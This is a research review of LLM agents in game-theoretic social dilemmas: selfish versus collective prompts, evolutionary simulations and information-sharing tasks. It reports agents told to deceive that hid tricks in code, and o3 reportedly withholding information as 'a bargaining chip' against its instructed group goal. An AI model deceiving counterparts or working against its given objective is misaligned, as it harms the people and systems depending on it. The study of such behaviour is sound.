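|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
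| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |

Default was the worst format for aggressive players in all four models, although it had been the best for them in GPT-4o, so there is probably no general rule about which format favours aggression. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that each percentage still depends on a single set of 25 strategies per attitude, so the extra runs leave some uncertainty.

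When strategies labelled aggressive win, the result can be fairly harmless. Refining helped Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies win partly by making them less aggressive. When two of them met under Default, they averaged 1.0 point a round, the score for constant mutual defection. After Refine they averaged 2.4, not far below the 3 points for constant cooperation.

### Eight adjectives

In the 2026 study, Willis and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all at low reasoning effort, on the public goods, collective-risk and common-pool resource games. There were two attitudes, Collective and Selfish, and four synonyms for each:

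- Collective: altruistic, benevolent, collective, prosocial.
- Selfish: individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested, selfish.

Each model wrote 128 strategies per synonym for each game. That makes 512 per model, attitude and game, and 9,216 in all.

The prompt asks the model to design, for example, "a selfish strategy" and later to align it with the selfish mindset. The prompts for the two attitudes are otherwise identical. The adjective works much like an objective but doesn't specify a quantity to maximise. "Altruistic" suggests a large weight on other people's payoffs, while "collective" could mean the total for the group. Unlike the 2025 study, this one has no neutral attitude as a baseline.

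The shared part of the prompt may also influence the strategies. It describes the opponents as independent strategies from other AI systems with no shared norms, and it includes a question about what the strategy does in the last round. Selfish strategies from all three models almost always defected in that round. Defecting then is the self-interested choice, but the question may have drawn attention to it.

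### Fingerprints and distances

To compare strategies, Willis and colleagues gave each program a behavioural fingerprint, a list of how often it cooperates after each possible history of its opponents' behaviour in a game with four players and seven rounds. Players see only how many of the other three cooperated, so each past round has four possible results. There is 1 possible history before the first round, 4 before the second, 16 before the third, and so on up to 4,096 before the seventh, for a total of 5,461. Since some programs make random choices, the researchers ran each program 30 times on each history and recorded how often it cooperated as a number between 0 and 1.

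The distance between a model's Collective and Selfish sets is then

Δ = (distance between the average fingerprints of the two sets) / (typical distance of a strategy from its own set's average)

A value of 1 means the gap between the sets is as large as the usual spread within them. Each pair of percentages in the table below gives the cooperation rate of the Collective strategies first and the Selfish strategies second, followed by Δ.

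| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8%, Δ = 2.0 | 79% / 19%, Δ = 1.7 | 51% / 28%, Δ = 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14%, Δ = 0.9 | 70% / 22%, Δ = 1.3 | 33% / 12%, Δ = 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9%, Δ = 1.8 | 91% / 24%, Δ = 2.0 | 67% / 15%, Δ = 1.4 |

The instruction worked in the expected direction in all nine cases, with none of the reversals that Han and colleagues found. It had the least effect on Gemini, whose Collective strategies set the strictest conditions for cooperating. In the public goods game, Gemini's Collective strategies most closely matched a rule of cooperating only if all three opponents had cooperated in the previous round. Those written by Claude and GPT most closely matched a rule that required only one opponent to have cooperated.

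The last round supplies 4,096 of the 5,461 numbers (75%) behind these cooperation rates, so the rates mainly reflect behaviour in that round. In the public goods game, Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated far more than those of the other models in every round except the last, but the 14% in the table shows little of this difference.

The weight on the last round may also help explain the small distances in the common-pool game. Taking double in the final round is best for both the group and the player, so three-quarters of the fingerprint comes from a round in which a perfect player would behave the same under either attitude. Most of the Collective strategies written by Claude and GPT didn't take double in that round, which kept the distances from being even smaller.

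Willis and colleagues also checked whether synonyms had similar effects, by comparing the strategies written under each word with those written under its three synonyms and under the opposite attitude. Every word matched its synonyms in every game except "collective" in the common-pool game, where all three models wrote strategies closer to the Selfish set than to those written under the other three words. One possible reason is that "collective" led the models to maximise the group's total, which requires the final grab from the pool, while "altruistic" and "benevolent" led them to hold back. "Collective" was also the weakest of the four words in the other two games, so an experimenter who used it alone would have found smaller effects.

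### Group welfare as the selfish share grows

Next, Willis and colleagues put each model's strategies into groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with every possible mix of Collective and Selfish players. They drew 200 random groups for each mix and measured welfare on their scale from 0 to 1.

In the public goods game, Claude's and GPT's groups did well until the share of Collective strategies fell to around 40%, and then their welfare collapsed. With a Selfish majority, GPT's groups came close to the worst possible total. Gemini's groups kept a good level of welfare even when every member was Selfish, probably because many of its Selfish strategies started by cooperating.

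Gemini's advantage depended on the game and the size of the group. In the common-pool game, it did well in groups of four with any mix of Selfish and Collective members, but in groups of 64 even an entirely Collective group reached only about 50% of the possible welfare. Claude and GPT kept welfare high at every group size when all members were Collective. In the collective-risk game, Claude needed about 40% Collective members to do well, GPT about 45% and Gemini about 50%. When most members were Selfish, welfare in that game fell faster in larger groups.

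A developer could not have predicted all of these results from the distances. Gemini responded weakly to the instruction, which protected small groups from selfish users but also meant that large groups gained little from collective users.

In the first version of the study, from February 2026, Willis and colleagues found that newer models tended to produce worse group outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The May version covers only the three current models and doesn't repeat this comparison. Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player results show no such decline within Anthropic's models. From an even start under Default, aggressive players won 2% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

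### Users who imitate each other

A user whose assistant earns little may switch to whatever works for somebody else. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. Each generation has four steps:

1. The simulation puts users into random groups of 4 or 64 until each has played four games. Each user's total payoff becomes a score between 0 and 1.
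2. Each user looks at one other user at random and copies that user's model and attitude with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(their score − own score))). The number β sets how strongly scores matter, and is 1 in the main experiment.
3. Each user's model and attitude each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random.
4. Anyone whose model or attitude has changed draws a new strategy from the matching set.

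With β = 1, users copy someone with an equal score 50% of the time and someone who scores 0.1 higher 52.5% of the time. This selection is mild, but it acts over 2,000 generations. If scores had no influence, each attitude would average 50% of users.

The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs, along with a check in which β was 4.

| Game and group size | Collective users, β = 1 | Welfare, β = 1 | Collective users, β = 4 | Welfare, β = 4 |
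|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 40% | 65% | 18% | 49% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 18% | 57% | 24% | 56% |
| Common pool, 4 | 56% | 91% | 12% | 94% |
| Public goods, 64 | 11% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 9% | 23% | 3% | 24% |
| Common pool, 64 | 19% | 15% | 6% | 8% |

In groups of 64, most users end up with Selfish assistants, and welfare is low in all three games. In the collective-risk game it is 23%, slightly below the 24% the group would get if nobody ever contributed. A group that contributes nothing scores above 0% because the worst possible result is to fall one contribution short and waste the contributions that were made.

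### Why larger groups turn selfish

Part of the reason is that the public goods multiplier stays at 2 whatever the size of the group. A contributor gets back 0.5 of each unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss on each unit contributed almost doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97.

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection also protects cooperation in small groups. If half of all users are Collective, about 1 in 16 groups of four will be entirely Collective and earn a lot, but an entirely Collective group of 64 will almost never form. This explanation relies partly on some Collective users landing in good groups by chance, and more games per generation should even out those differences. But raising the number of games from 4 to 16 barely changed the Collective share in groups of four, which stayed at 40% in the public goods game and fell from 56% to 54% in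 the common-pool game.

Reciprocity seems to explain this result better. Most Collective strategies cooperate only if enough others do, so a Selfish player in a group of four can easily end cooperation and do worse as a result. In a group of 64, one defector is hard to notice. Claude's altruistic program, for instance, keeps contributing as long as half of the others do, so dozens of players could exploit it before it stopped.

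*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) supports the idea that reciprocity matters. It compares honest and deceptive agents that can talk to each other. Selection drove out the deceivers in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a cooperator can stop cooperating with a particular partner, but free-riders prospered in the public goods game, where nobody can exclude them from the benefits.

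Small groups slow the spread of selfish instructions but may not stop it. With the stronger selection in the last two columns of the table, Collective users fell below a quarter of all users even in groups of four. Yet welfare in the common-pool game rose to 94%, because 87% of users had switched to Gemini with a Selfish instruction, and Gemini's Selfish strategies conserve the stock in small groups. Selfish instructions can therefore spread without ruining a shared resource, depending on the strategies the model writes when told to be selfish.

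### Instructions that change as they spread

The 512 users could copy only a fixed set of instructions, but in some other experiments the text changes from one generation to the next. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had agents play a repeated donation game for ten generations. The top half survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and only slightly among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, while GPT-4o agents converged on mutual defection.

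Rewriting may contribute to these trends alongside selection, because a model that rewrites a strategy may push it in a certain direction each time, whichever agents survive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this objection, which Vallinder and Hughes also acknowledge. The paper's experiment evolves system prompts and includes a neutral condition without selection to reveal any drift caused by rewriting.

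GPT-4o agents didn't always end up defecting either. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents on a network played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their strategies were written as prompts that multiplied and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in English, French and Hindi, though its stability depended heavily on the network's shape. The game, the network and the way prompts changed all differed from those in the donation experiment, so it is hard to tell which of them explains the different result.

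### Agents that read each other's programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied games in which agents write their strategies as programs, and each program receives the other's source code as input. Before writing a new program, each agent also sees the code its opponent used in the previous round. The researchers ran ten rounds with the model Kimi K2 and repeated the experiment ten times. In a separate test, Kimi K2 could usually tell from the code alone whether a strategy would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. It was right 87% of the time when it reasoned step by step.

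The agents had one of three objectives:

- Score maximisation: maximise your final score, be efficient and strategic, and defend against attempts to reduce it.
- Cooperative score maximisation: maximise your final score in the most cooperative way available, without deceiving the opponent or harming its performance, but defend yourself if necessary.
- Deceptive score maximisation: maximise your final score, and consider misleading the opponent wherever this helps.

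All three prompts begin with the same sentence about maximising the agent's own score. The "cooperative" prompt mostly limits the means an agent may use, and gives no clear weight to the opponent's payoff. The deceptive prompt is also longer and includes advice on hiding a trick in the code, so the prompts differ in more than one way.

The two games were a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

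Agents of all three types generally scored best against cooperative opponents, which they exploited moderately. Plain score maximisers did best in the Coin Game, and results in the prisoner's dilemma were mixed. The deceptive agents did not beat their opponents by much in either game.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used GPT-4o to classify how each program responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences, sometimes copied the opponent's logic and rarely tried to exploit it. Deceptive agents tried exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. Plain score maximisers mixed defence with exploitation. GPT-4o also read each agent's private plan, where the deceptive agents were instructed to describe their deceptions, so the count of feints may include tricks that do not appear in the code.

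In one published example, the task description seems to have interfered with the objective. A deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to predict its opponent's next step and hide the calculation behind a decoy function and misleading comments. The finished program predicts the opponent's step but has no decoy and no comments. The request for code had included an instruction not to write any comments.

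The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the agents could learn from earlier results instead. In the prisoner's dilemma the programs became simpler and converged on variants of tit-for-tat, while in the Coin Game they mostly became more complex.

To see which objective would spread, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the replicator equation, a standard model of selection. If xᵢ is the share of the population with objective i, then

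rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (average payoff of objective i − average payoff of the whole population)

In the Coin Game, plain score maximisation took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, entirely cooperative and entirely deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner think cooperation survived there because tit-for-tat is easy to write as a program, whereas a cooperative strategy for the Coin Game also has to handle movement around a grid.

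## Stating a selfish goal where no goal was given

Most of the experiments so far gave their agents an objective, even when the researchers meant to vary only a character. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do without one, and how their behaviour changes when the prompt states a selfish goal. The study shares some researchers with the interrogation game, as well as four of its five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20). The fifth model is GPT-5.6 Luna.

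### When giving helps nobody

In this version of the collective-risk game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone then sees all six contributions. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, all players keep the money they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with probability p. Nobody gets money back from the pool in either case.

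The rules come from an experiment on climate change with human players. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* explains that the money from successful groups in that experiment paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. Human players could therefore do some good outside the game. In the models' version, contributions only protect players from the lottery.

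Together the players start with 240 units. Suppose they put X units into the pool:

- If the pool reaches the target, they keep 240 − X. This is highest when X is exactly 120, which leaves 20 units each.
- If it misses the target, they keep (1 − p)(240 − X) on average. This is highest when X is 0, which leaves 40(1 − p) each.

When p is below 1/2, giving nothing is better for the group, because 40(1 − p) is more than 20. When p is above 1/2, meeting the target exactly is better. Players who give nothing average 36 units instead of 20 at p = 0.1, but only 4 at p = 0.9.

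When p is above 1/2, a selfish player's best choice depends on what the others do. If the other five each give 20 units in total and p is 0.9, the sixth should also give 20. If the others give nothing, the sixth cannot reach 120 units alone and should keep everything.

At p = 0 the savings are safe whether or not the pool reaches 120. Each unit given costs the giver 1 unit and benefits no one else, so selfish, cooperative and system-level objectives all favour giving nothing, whatever weight an agent puts on other players' payoffs. In a public goods game, by contrast, an agent may give out of generosity.

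### The prompts

Six copies of one model played each game. Every prompt contained the rules and the full record of contributions, but not the running total, and none included a persona line. Huynh and colleagues compared these versions:

1. **Base prompt.** The pool is a "climate account", the group "must" reach the target, and failure risks a "disaster". The prompt also names the game as a social dilemma. It states no goal for the player, but it hints at an equal split twice, by mentioning an average of 2 per player per round and the 20 units left after giving 2 every time.
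2. **No hint.** This is the base prompt without those two phrases.
3. **Neutral wording.** The pool becomes a "shared account" and the target a "threshold". The moral language and the name of the game disappear, but the hints stay.
4. **Goal stated.** This adds three sentences to the start of the neutral prompt. They introduce a paid economics experiment, tell the player that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff", and explain that there are no right or wrong answers, so the player should do whatever best serves its own outcome.
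5. **Two rewordings.** These rephrase the base prompt, the second in a very formal style, and keep all the rules and hints.

Huynh and colleagues ran the base prompt at eleven risk levels from 0 to 1, and the neutral and goal-stated versions at 0, 0.1 and 0.9. They didn't run the no-hint version at zero risk, so every prompt in that test included the hint to give 2 per round. The hint may partly explain why models gave there.

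### What the models gave

The table shows the average number of units each player gave over the whole game, out of 40. Each entry lists the result for the base prompt, then for the neutral wording, then for the version with the goal stated. Each number comes from ten games.

| Model | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 / 18.0 / 0.3 | 20.6 / 20.9 / 19.8 | 21.2 / 21.2 / 20.2 |
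| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 / 19.9 / 1.4 | 20.0 / 20.0 / 20.2 | 20.0 / 20.0 / 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 20.0 / 19.4 / 7.7 | 19.8 / 19.4 / 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 / 18.1 / 4.8 | 18.4 / 18.9 / 6.4 | 18.4 / 18.6 / 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 / 39.8 / 36.7 | 31.9 / 39.4 / 36.7 | 38.2 / 40.0 / 38.7 |

Under the base prompt, four of the five models gave about as much at zero risk as at any other level. The exception, GPT, gave nothing at p = 0 but about 20 units at every positive risk, so it responded to whether there was a risk but not to its size. Neutral wording made little difference at zero risk, apart from a small drop for Claude, so the climate and disaster wording can't be the main reason for giving.

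At zero risk, stating the selfish goal made Claude, Gemini and Qwen give much less, but it barely changed how much Grok gave. Claude's average fell to 0.3 units, and 53 of its 60 players gave nothing. Gemini's average fell almost as far. Of Qwen's 60 players, 42 still gave something.

At positive risk, Claude and Gemini still contributed the fair share of 20 units when the prompt stated the selfish goal. Only GPT gave little at p = 0.1 and the fair share at p = 0.9. This left its players better off at p = 0.1, where they kept about 29 units each on average, compared with about 20 under the base prompt. At p = 0.9, its groups reached the target in nine games out of ten with the selfish goal and in seven without it, but ten games are too few to conclude much from that difference.

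Groups of Qwen agents never reached the target when the prompt stated the selfish goal. At p = 0.9, the agents gave 10.1 units each and kept about 3 on average, less than the 4 they would have kept by giving nothing.

Paying a fair share at low risk is not necessarily a mistake, because a cautious player may prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. Huynh and colleagues work out how cautious it would have to be, using the standard utility function w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), where w is the final amount of money and a higher γ means a stronger dislike of risk. When γ is below 1, the player prefers the certain 20 units if

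γ ≥ 1 − log₂(1 / (1 − p))

At p = 0.1, an agent must have a risk-aversion coefficient γ of at least 0.85 to prefer a certain 20 to a 90% chance of 40. With γ at 1 or above, any risk of ending up with nothing is enough to make it prefer the certain 20. Strong risk aversion could therefore explain why Claude and Gemini, once they had a selfish goal, gave almost nothing at zero risk and a fair share at both 0.1 and 0.9. It can't explain giving at p = 0, where both the 20 and the 40 are certain.

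### Edits that stated no goal

Some other edits had larger effects than the goal did when the risk was above zero. Averaged over p = 0.1 and 0.9, removing the equal-split hint raised Qwen's giving from 18.4 to 34.7 units and Grok's from 35.1 to the maximum of 40. The other three models' averages changed by no more than one unit.

The hint seems to have limited how much Qwen gave. Under the base prompt, Qwen's players usually gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups reached the target in 2 of 110 games. Without the hint, the groups reached it in all 30 games, but the players gave so much more than needed that they earned 5.2 units each, compared with 10.8 in a repeat of the base prompt.

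The formal rewording reduced Grok's giving from 35.1 to 20.6 units without changing the rules. An experimenter who had started with that version would have concluded that Grok gives roughly a fair share, like the other models. The goal statement had a smaller effect at positive risk, where the largest change was a fall of 10.2 units for Qwen. Huynh and colleagues didn't test the rewordings at zero risk, so Grok's giving at p = 0 may also depend on the phrasing.

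### The equal split as a default

Gemini's players gave exactly 2 units in every round in 99.7% of cases under the base prompt. They did so almost as often without the hint, and could have worked out the figure by dividing 120 by six players and ten rounds. Huynh and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which their experiment tests directly. The equal split may be a focal point, an option that stands out enough for players to settle on it without discussion. Training after the initial phase may also have taught models to contribute their share unless instructed otherwise.

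*Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested also typically split the money 50/50 in the dictator game, whatever the system prompt, the amount or the unit. When models departed from this, they tended to be more generous, except Qwen, which was more often selfish. Fairness could explain the equal splits, since the other player gains from them, but giving 20 units to the pool at zero risk benefits nobody, so habit is a more likely explanation there.

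This default also leaves no margin for a partner that gives less. Groups of six Gemini players reached the target in every game. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one player with Qwen, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen nearly always gave nothing in the last round. Claude's groups, which tended to give slightly more than necessary, succeeded in all 30 games with the same replacement.

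### Correct answers and unchanged play

The models may have given the same amount at every positive risk because they couldn't work out which choice paid more. To check this, Huynh and colleagues repeated the base-prompt games at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and questioned one player in rounds 1, 5 and 10. They asked the questions in separate calls, so the answers couldn't affect the game.

In the main question, the model had to say which of two plans had the higher average payoff, or that they were equal. In plan A, the player gives 2 in every round, the group reaches the target and the player finishes with 20. In plan B, the player gives nothing, the group misses the target and the player keeps 40 unless disaster strikes, which happens with probability p. The correct answer is B at p = 0.1, equal at 0.5 and A at 0.9.

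| Model | Correct answers | Chose plan B, p = 0.1 → 0.9 | Units the same player gave, p = 0.1 → 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% → 0% | 20.2 → 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 99% | 100% → 3% | 20.0 → 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84% | 93% → 7% | 20.0 → 19.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 100% → 100% | 18.0 → 18.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46% | 77% → 67% | 32.8 → 34.4 |

As the risk rose, Claude, Gemini and GPT almost completely reversed their answers about whether giving nothing paid more, but the amount they gave barely changed. Qwen always answered that giving nothing paid more, then gave 18 units. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly, so they could at least find the numbers in the prompt.

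Other researchers call this kind of mismatch a knowing-doing gap. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. It first calculates a score for each option, then has to act on those scores. The researchers check both the calculation and the choice. A model that calculates correctly but picks an option its scores don't favour has clearly failed at its task.

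Huynh and colleagues' result is harder to interpret, because the base prompt never tells the player to maximise its average cash. Claude could know which plan pays more and still have no instruction to choose it. A mismatch between answers and play would mean more in the goal-stated version, but the researchers asked no questions there. GPT's play in that version did change with the risk, in the same direction as its earlier answers. Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 units at p = 0.1, so for them the mismatch probably remains, unless they are very risk-averse. The goal sentence doesn't rule out risk aversion, because it mentions final cash but not average cash.

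The question was also simpler than the game because it offered two complete plans with fixed outcomes, while a player has to choose among three amounts ten times and guess what five others will do. This difference may matter because in the strategic games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models often had accurate information about the game but used it poorly when choosing a move. For GPT-5.4 mini, this gap largely disappeared in games with two actions and returned in games with three.

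An agent may also play badly because it lacks information. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test of agents on long business tasks, therefore compares each agent with a reference player that has only the same information. Huynh and colleagues faced a similar problem when they placed one model among five scripted players. The best response to partners that always give 4 is to give nothing, but a model can't know in the first round that its partners will do this.

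They dealt with this by counting what each model gave once the pool had passed 120, which happened after round 6 at the latest. No belief about the partners could justify giving after that point. Gemini and GPT gave nothing more, Claude gave about 1 unit per game, Qwen gave 8.1 and Grok gave 16.2. Mistakes in adding up the pool could explain some of this, since the prompt didn't show the total. These games also used the base prompt, so they don't show whether a stated goal would have stopped the waste.

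### Any goal, or a selfish one?

The added goal sentence gave the agents a goal that was both explicit and selfish. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having an explicit goal from the effect of that goal being selfish, because they didn't test a version with a goal for the group's payoff.

When the prompt states no goal, the most obvious thing in it to aim for is the target of 120. A model may try to reach that target even when doing so protects nothing. If so, any clear statement that the goal is cash might be enough to stop the models from giving. Alternatively, the models may have a cooperative habit that only a selfish instruction can override.

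The results fit both explanations, because at all three risk levels in the goal test the best plan for a selfish player is also the best for the group. At p = 0 and p = 0.1, everyone should give nothing. At p = 0.9, the group does best if everyone gives a fair share, and a selfish player should give its share if the others do. GPT's fall from 19.4 to 7.7 units at p = 0.1 is therefore a change that a system-level agent should make too. Even if the other five players had each given 20 units, the group would have kept more on average if the sixth had given nothing (0.9 × 140 = 126 units) than if it had also given 20 (120 units).

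The opening also introduces a paid economics experiment. The neutral prompt already describes a group experiment with cash payoffs, but the extra words might lead a model to imitate participants in economics studies. The statement that there are no right or wrong answers could also affect behaviour if a model had been treating the target as the correct answer.

Experimental economists pay human participants partly to know what the participants are trying to get. Models are not paid, and researchers disagree about whether to mention payment to them. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed twelve published studies and found that four described a hypothetical payment, six did not, and two did so for only some tasks.

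In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) offered 23 models money for each correct answer on tasks such as adding numbers and solving sudoku puzzles. They also told some of the models to behave like human participants. Neither the money nor the instruction had a detectable effect on accuracy. This is weak evidence about giving, because the correct answer is the same whether or not the model is paid. In experiments with older models, Wang and colleagues found that personas such as occupations changed the models' choices in games about sharing and risk, but not the consistency of those choices. The words "participant in a paid economics experiment" could likewise affect giving without affecting accuracy.

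### Prompts that would separate the effects

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, came close to the missing design. Their agents played a two-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. One prompt gave only the rules, another added "Prioritize collective welfare", and a third added "Prioritize maximizing your self-payoff". This shows how far each goal moves an agent from its default. But the two goals favour opposite moves in this game, so the design can't show whether either kind of goal would stop pointless giving. The collective-risk game at p = 0 can show this.

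A follow-up could test the neutral prompt alone, with a selfish goal added, and with a group goal added. The selfish goal could be "The only thing that matters to you is your own average final cash payoff". The group goal could be the same sentence with "your own average final cash payoff" replaced by "the average total final cash payoff of all six players". Running each version with and without the sentence about a paid experiment would make six prompts.

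If the selfish goal and the group goal both reduced giving at p = 0 to almost nothing, an explicit goal of either kind would be enough to produce the effect. If only the selfish goal did, the models would probably be associating the group's interest with giving, without checking whether giving helps. The prompt that mentions a paid experiment but no goal would show how much that mention alone affects giving.

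A test of direction needs a situation in which the two goals call for different moves. One option is to set p at 0.3 and tell the agent that the other five players will each give 2 in every round:

| Agent's total contribution | Agent's average payoff | Group's average total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 98 |
| 20 | 20 | 120 |

A selfish agent should keep its money, and a system-level agent should give 20 units. An agent with a cooperative objective should give if it weights each of the other players' payoffs at more than about 0.27. The word "average" in the goal sentences matters because, without it, a selfish agent with a γ of only 0.49 would have reason to pay for safety at this risk. Huynh and colleagues have already tested this situation with the base prompt, but they didn't tell the models what their partners would do. Claude, Gemini and GPT gave between 20 and 22 units, Qwen gave 18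 and Grok gave 32.

The follow-up would also need several phrasings of each goal, since Huynh and colleagues tested only one. In Long and Teplica's first study, telling GPT-4o that it was playing against itself made it give about 3 points more per round when both players had the selfish goal, and about 2 points less when they had the collective goal. After the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons and stopped repeating the rules each round, both differences shrank to less than half a point.

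## Telling agents to maximise the total for the group

Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk experiment included a selfish goal but no group goal. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave every agent a group goal, in a setting where agents lose nothing by helping others.

Ten copies of one model work for an invented company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with a different set. Every agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. An agent that holds all four can submit the task to earn $10,000, and then gets a new one. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can send as many requests, replies and submissions as it likes, and it keeps a copy of any piece it sends.

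The prompt contains the sentence "Your goal is maximizing the system's overall revenue", followed by an instruction to cooperate with the other agents to achieve this. The system-level objective is to maximise W, which here is the agents' total revenue. When one agent sends a piece that lets another finish a task, W rises by $10,000 but the sender's own revenue stays the same. Yadav and colleagues call this difference between the objective and the individual payoffs the "instruction-utility gap". An agent that gives any positive weight to the others' revenue would send the piece, a selfish agent would be indifferent, and a spiteful one would withhold it.

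The payoffs are neutral only for a single reply in isolation. Over 20 rounds, a selfish agent might gain by helping others who return the favour, or by withholding information until it gets something in exchange. An agent that withholds information could therefore be bargaining for itself rather than trying to harm anyone.

Yadav and colleagues wrote a simple program to find the best possible result. It requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits every finished task. Requests take one round and submissions the next, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. The program averaged 204, because pieces spread among the agents and later tasks need fewer requests.

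Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 78.9% of this ceiling, Claude Sonnet 4 64.7% and o3-mini 50.4%. o3 achieved only 16.9%, although it is a more capable model than o3-mini. Across all eight models, the results had almost no correlation with a popular ranking of general ability (r = 0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. With 20 agents instead of ten, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o3 stayed within about six percentage points of these results, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 51% and DeepSeek-R1 from over 40% to 20%.

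Every agent had the same objective, so these scores show how far each model fell short of that objective but not how much the objective changed its behaviour. We can't tell whether o3 would have shared less with a selfish objective or with none. All eight models date from 2025 and have since been superseded, so the ranking is weak evidence about current agents. The method is still useful because it is designed to separate agents that won't help from agents that can't do the job.

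### Automating half of the exchange

In one version of the experiment, software sent every necessary request and the agents decided whether to reply. Yadav and colleagues treat a low score in this version as a sign of unwillingness. In another, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents decided what to ask for and when to submit. They treat a low score there as a sign of incompetence. The table gives each result as a share of the 204-task ceiling.

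| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

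Gemini 2.5 Flash fits this reading well. It performed well when software made requests on its behalf and badly when it had to make them itself, so it seems to have shared information when asked but been poor at requesting it. The results for o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini suggest the opposite, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models chose to withhold information.

This conclusion doesn't fit o3-mini well. Its agents finished about 103 tasks when they wrote their own requests, but only about 35 when software wrote the requests. If unwillingness to reply were the only problem, automating the requests should not have reduced the number of finished tasks. In the ordinary version, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests, so it doesn't seem to have been withholding.

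With automated requests, o3-mini's response rate fell to 76.5%, but missed replies alone probably can't explain the whole collapse. If the agents missed replies at random and the software asked again every round, gathering four pieces would take about two rounds instead of one, and the group could still reach roughly two-thirds of the ceiling. The agents also submitted only 60.7% of the tasks they had all the pieces for, down from 95.4% in the ordinary version.

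Withholding explains GPT-5-mini's results even less well. When requests were automated, it answered 65.0% of them, up from 45.4%, but finished half as many tasks. Its submission rate fell from 95.1% to 70.5%.

One possible explanation is that automated requests give each agent more messages to deal with and distract it from its own tasks. Automated replies remove that work, so a high score in that version shows that an agent can request and submit when it has nothing else to do. Researchers could test this explanation by automating submissions as well as requests, so that agents only have to reply.

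The response rates are also uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives o3-mini's ordinary rate as 70.5%, apparently for the same runs. A low rate isn't always harmful, because one reply is enough when several agents hold the same piece. In a later test, DeepSeek-R1 reached 82% of the ceiling while answering only 57% of requests.

Each agent also wrote a private note every round, which provides separate evidence of what it was trying to do. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 0.1% of o3-mini's. In one note, o3 described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". The evidence of deliberate withholding is therefore much stronger for o3 than for o3-mini.

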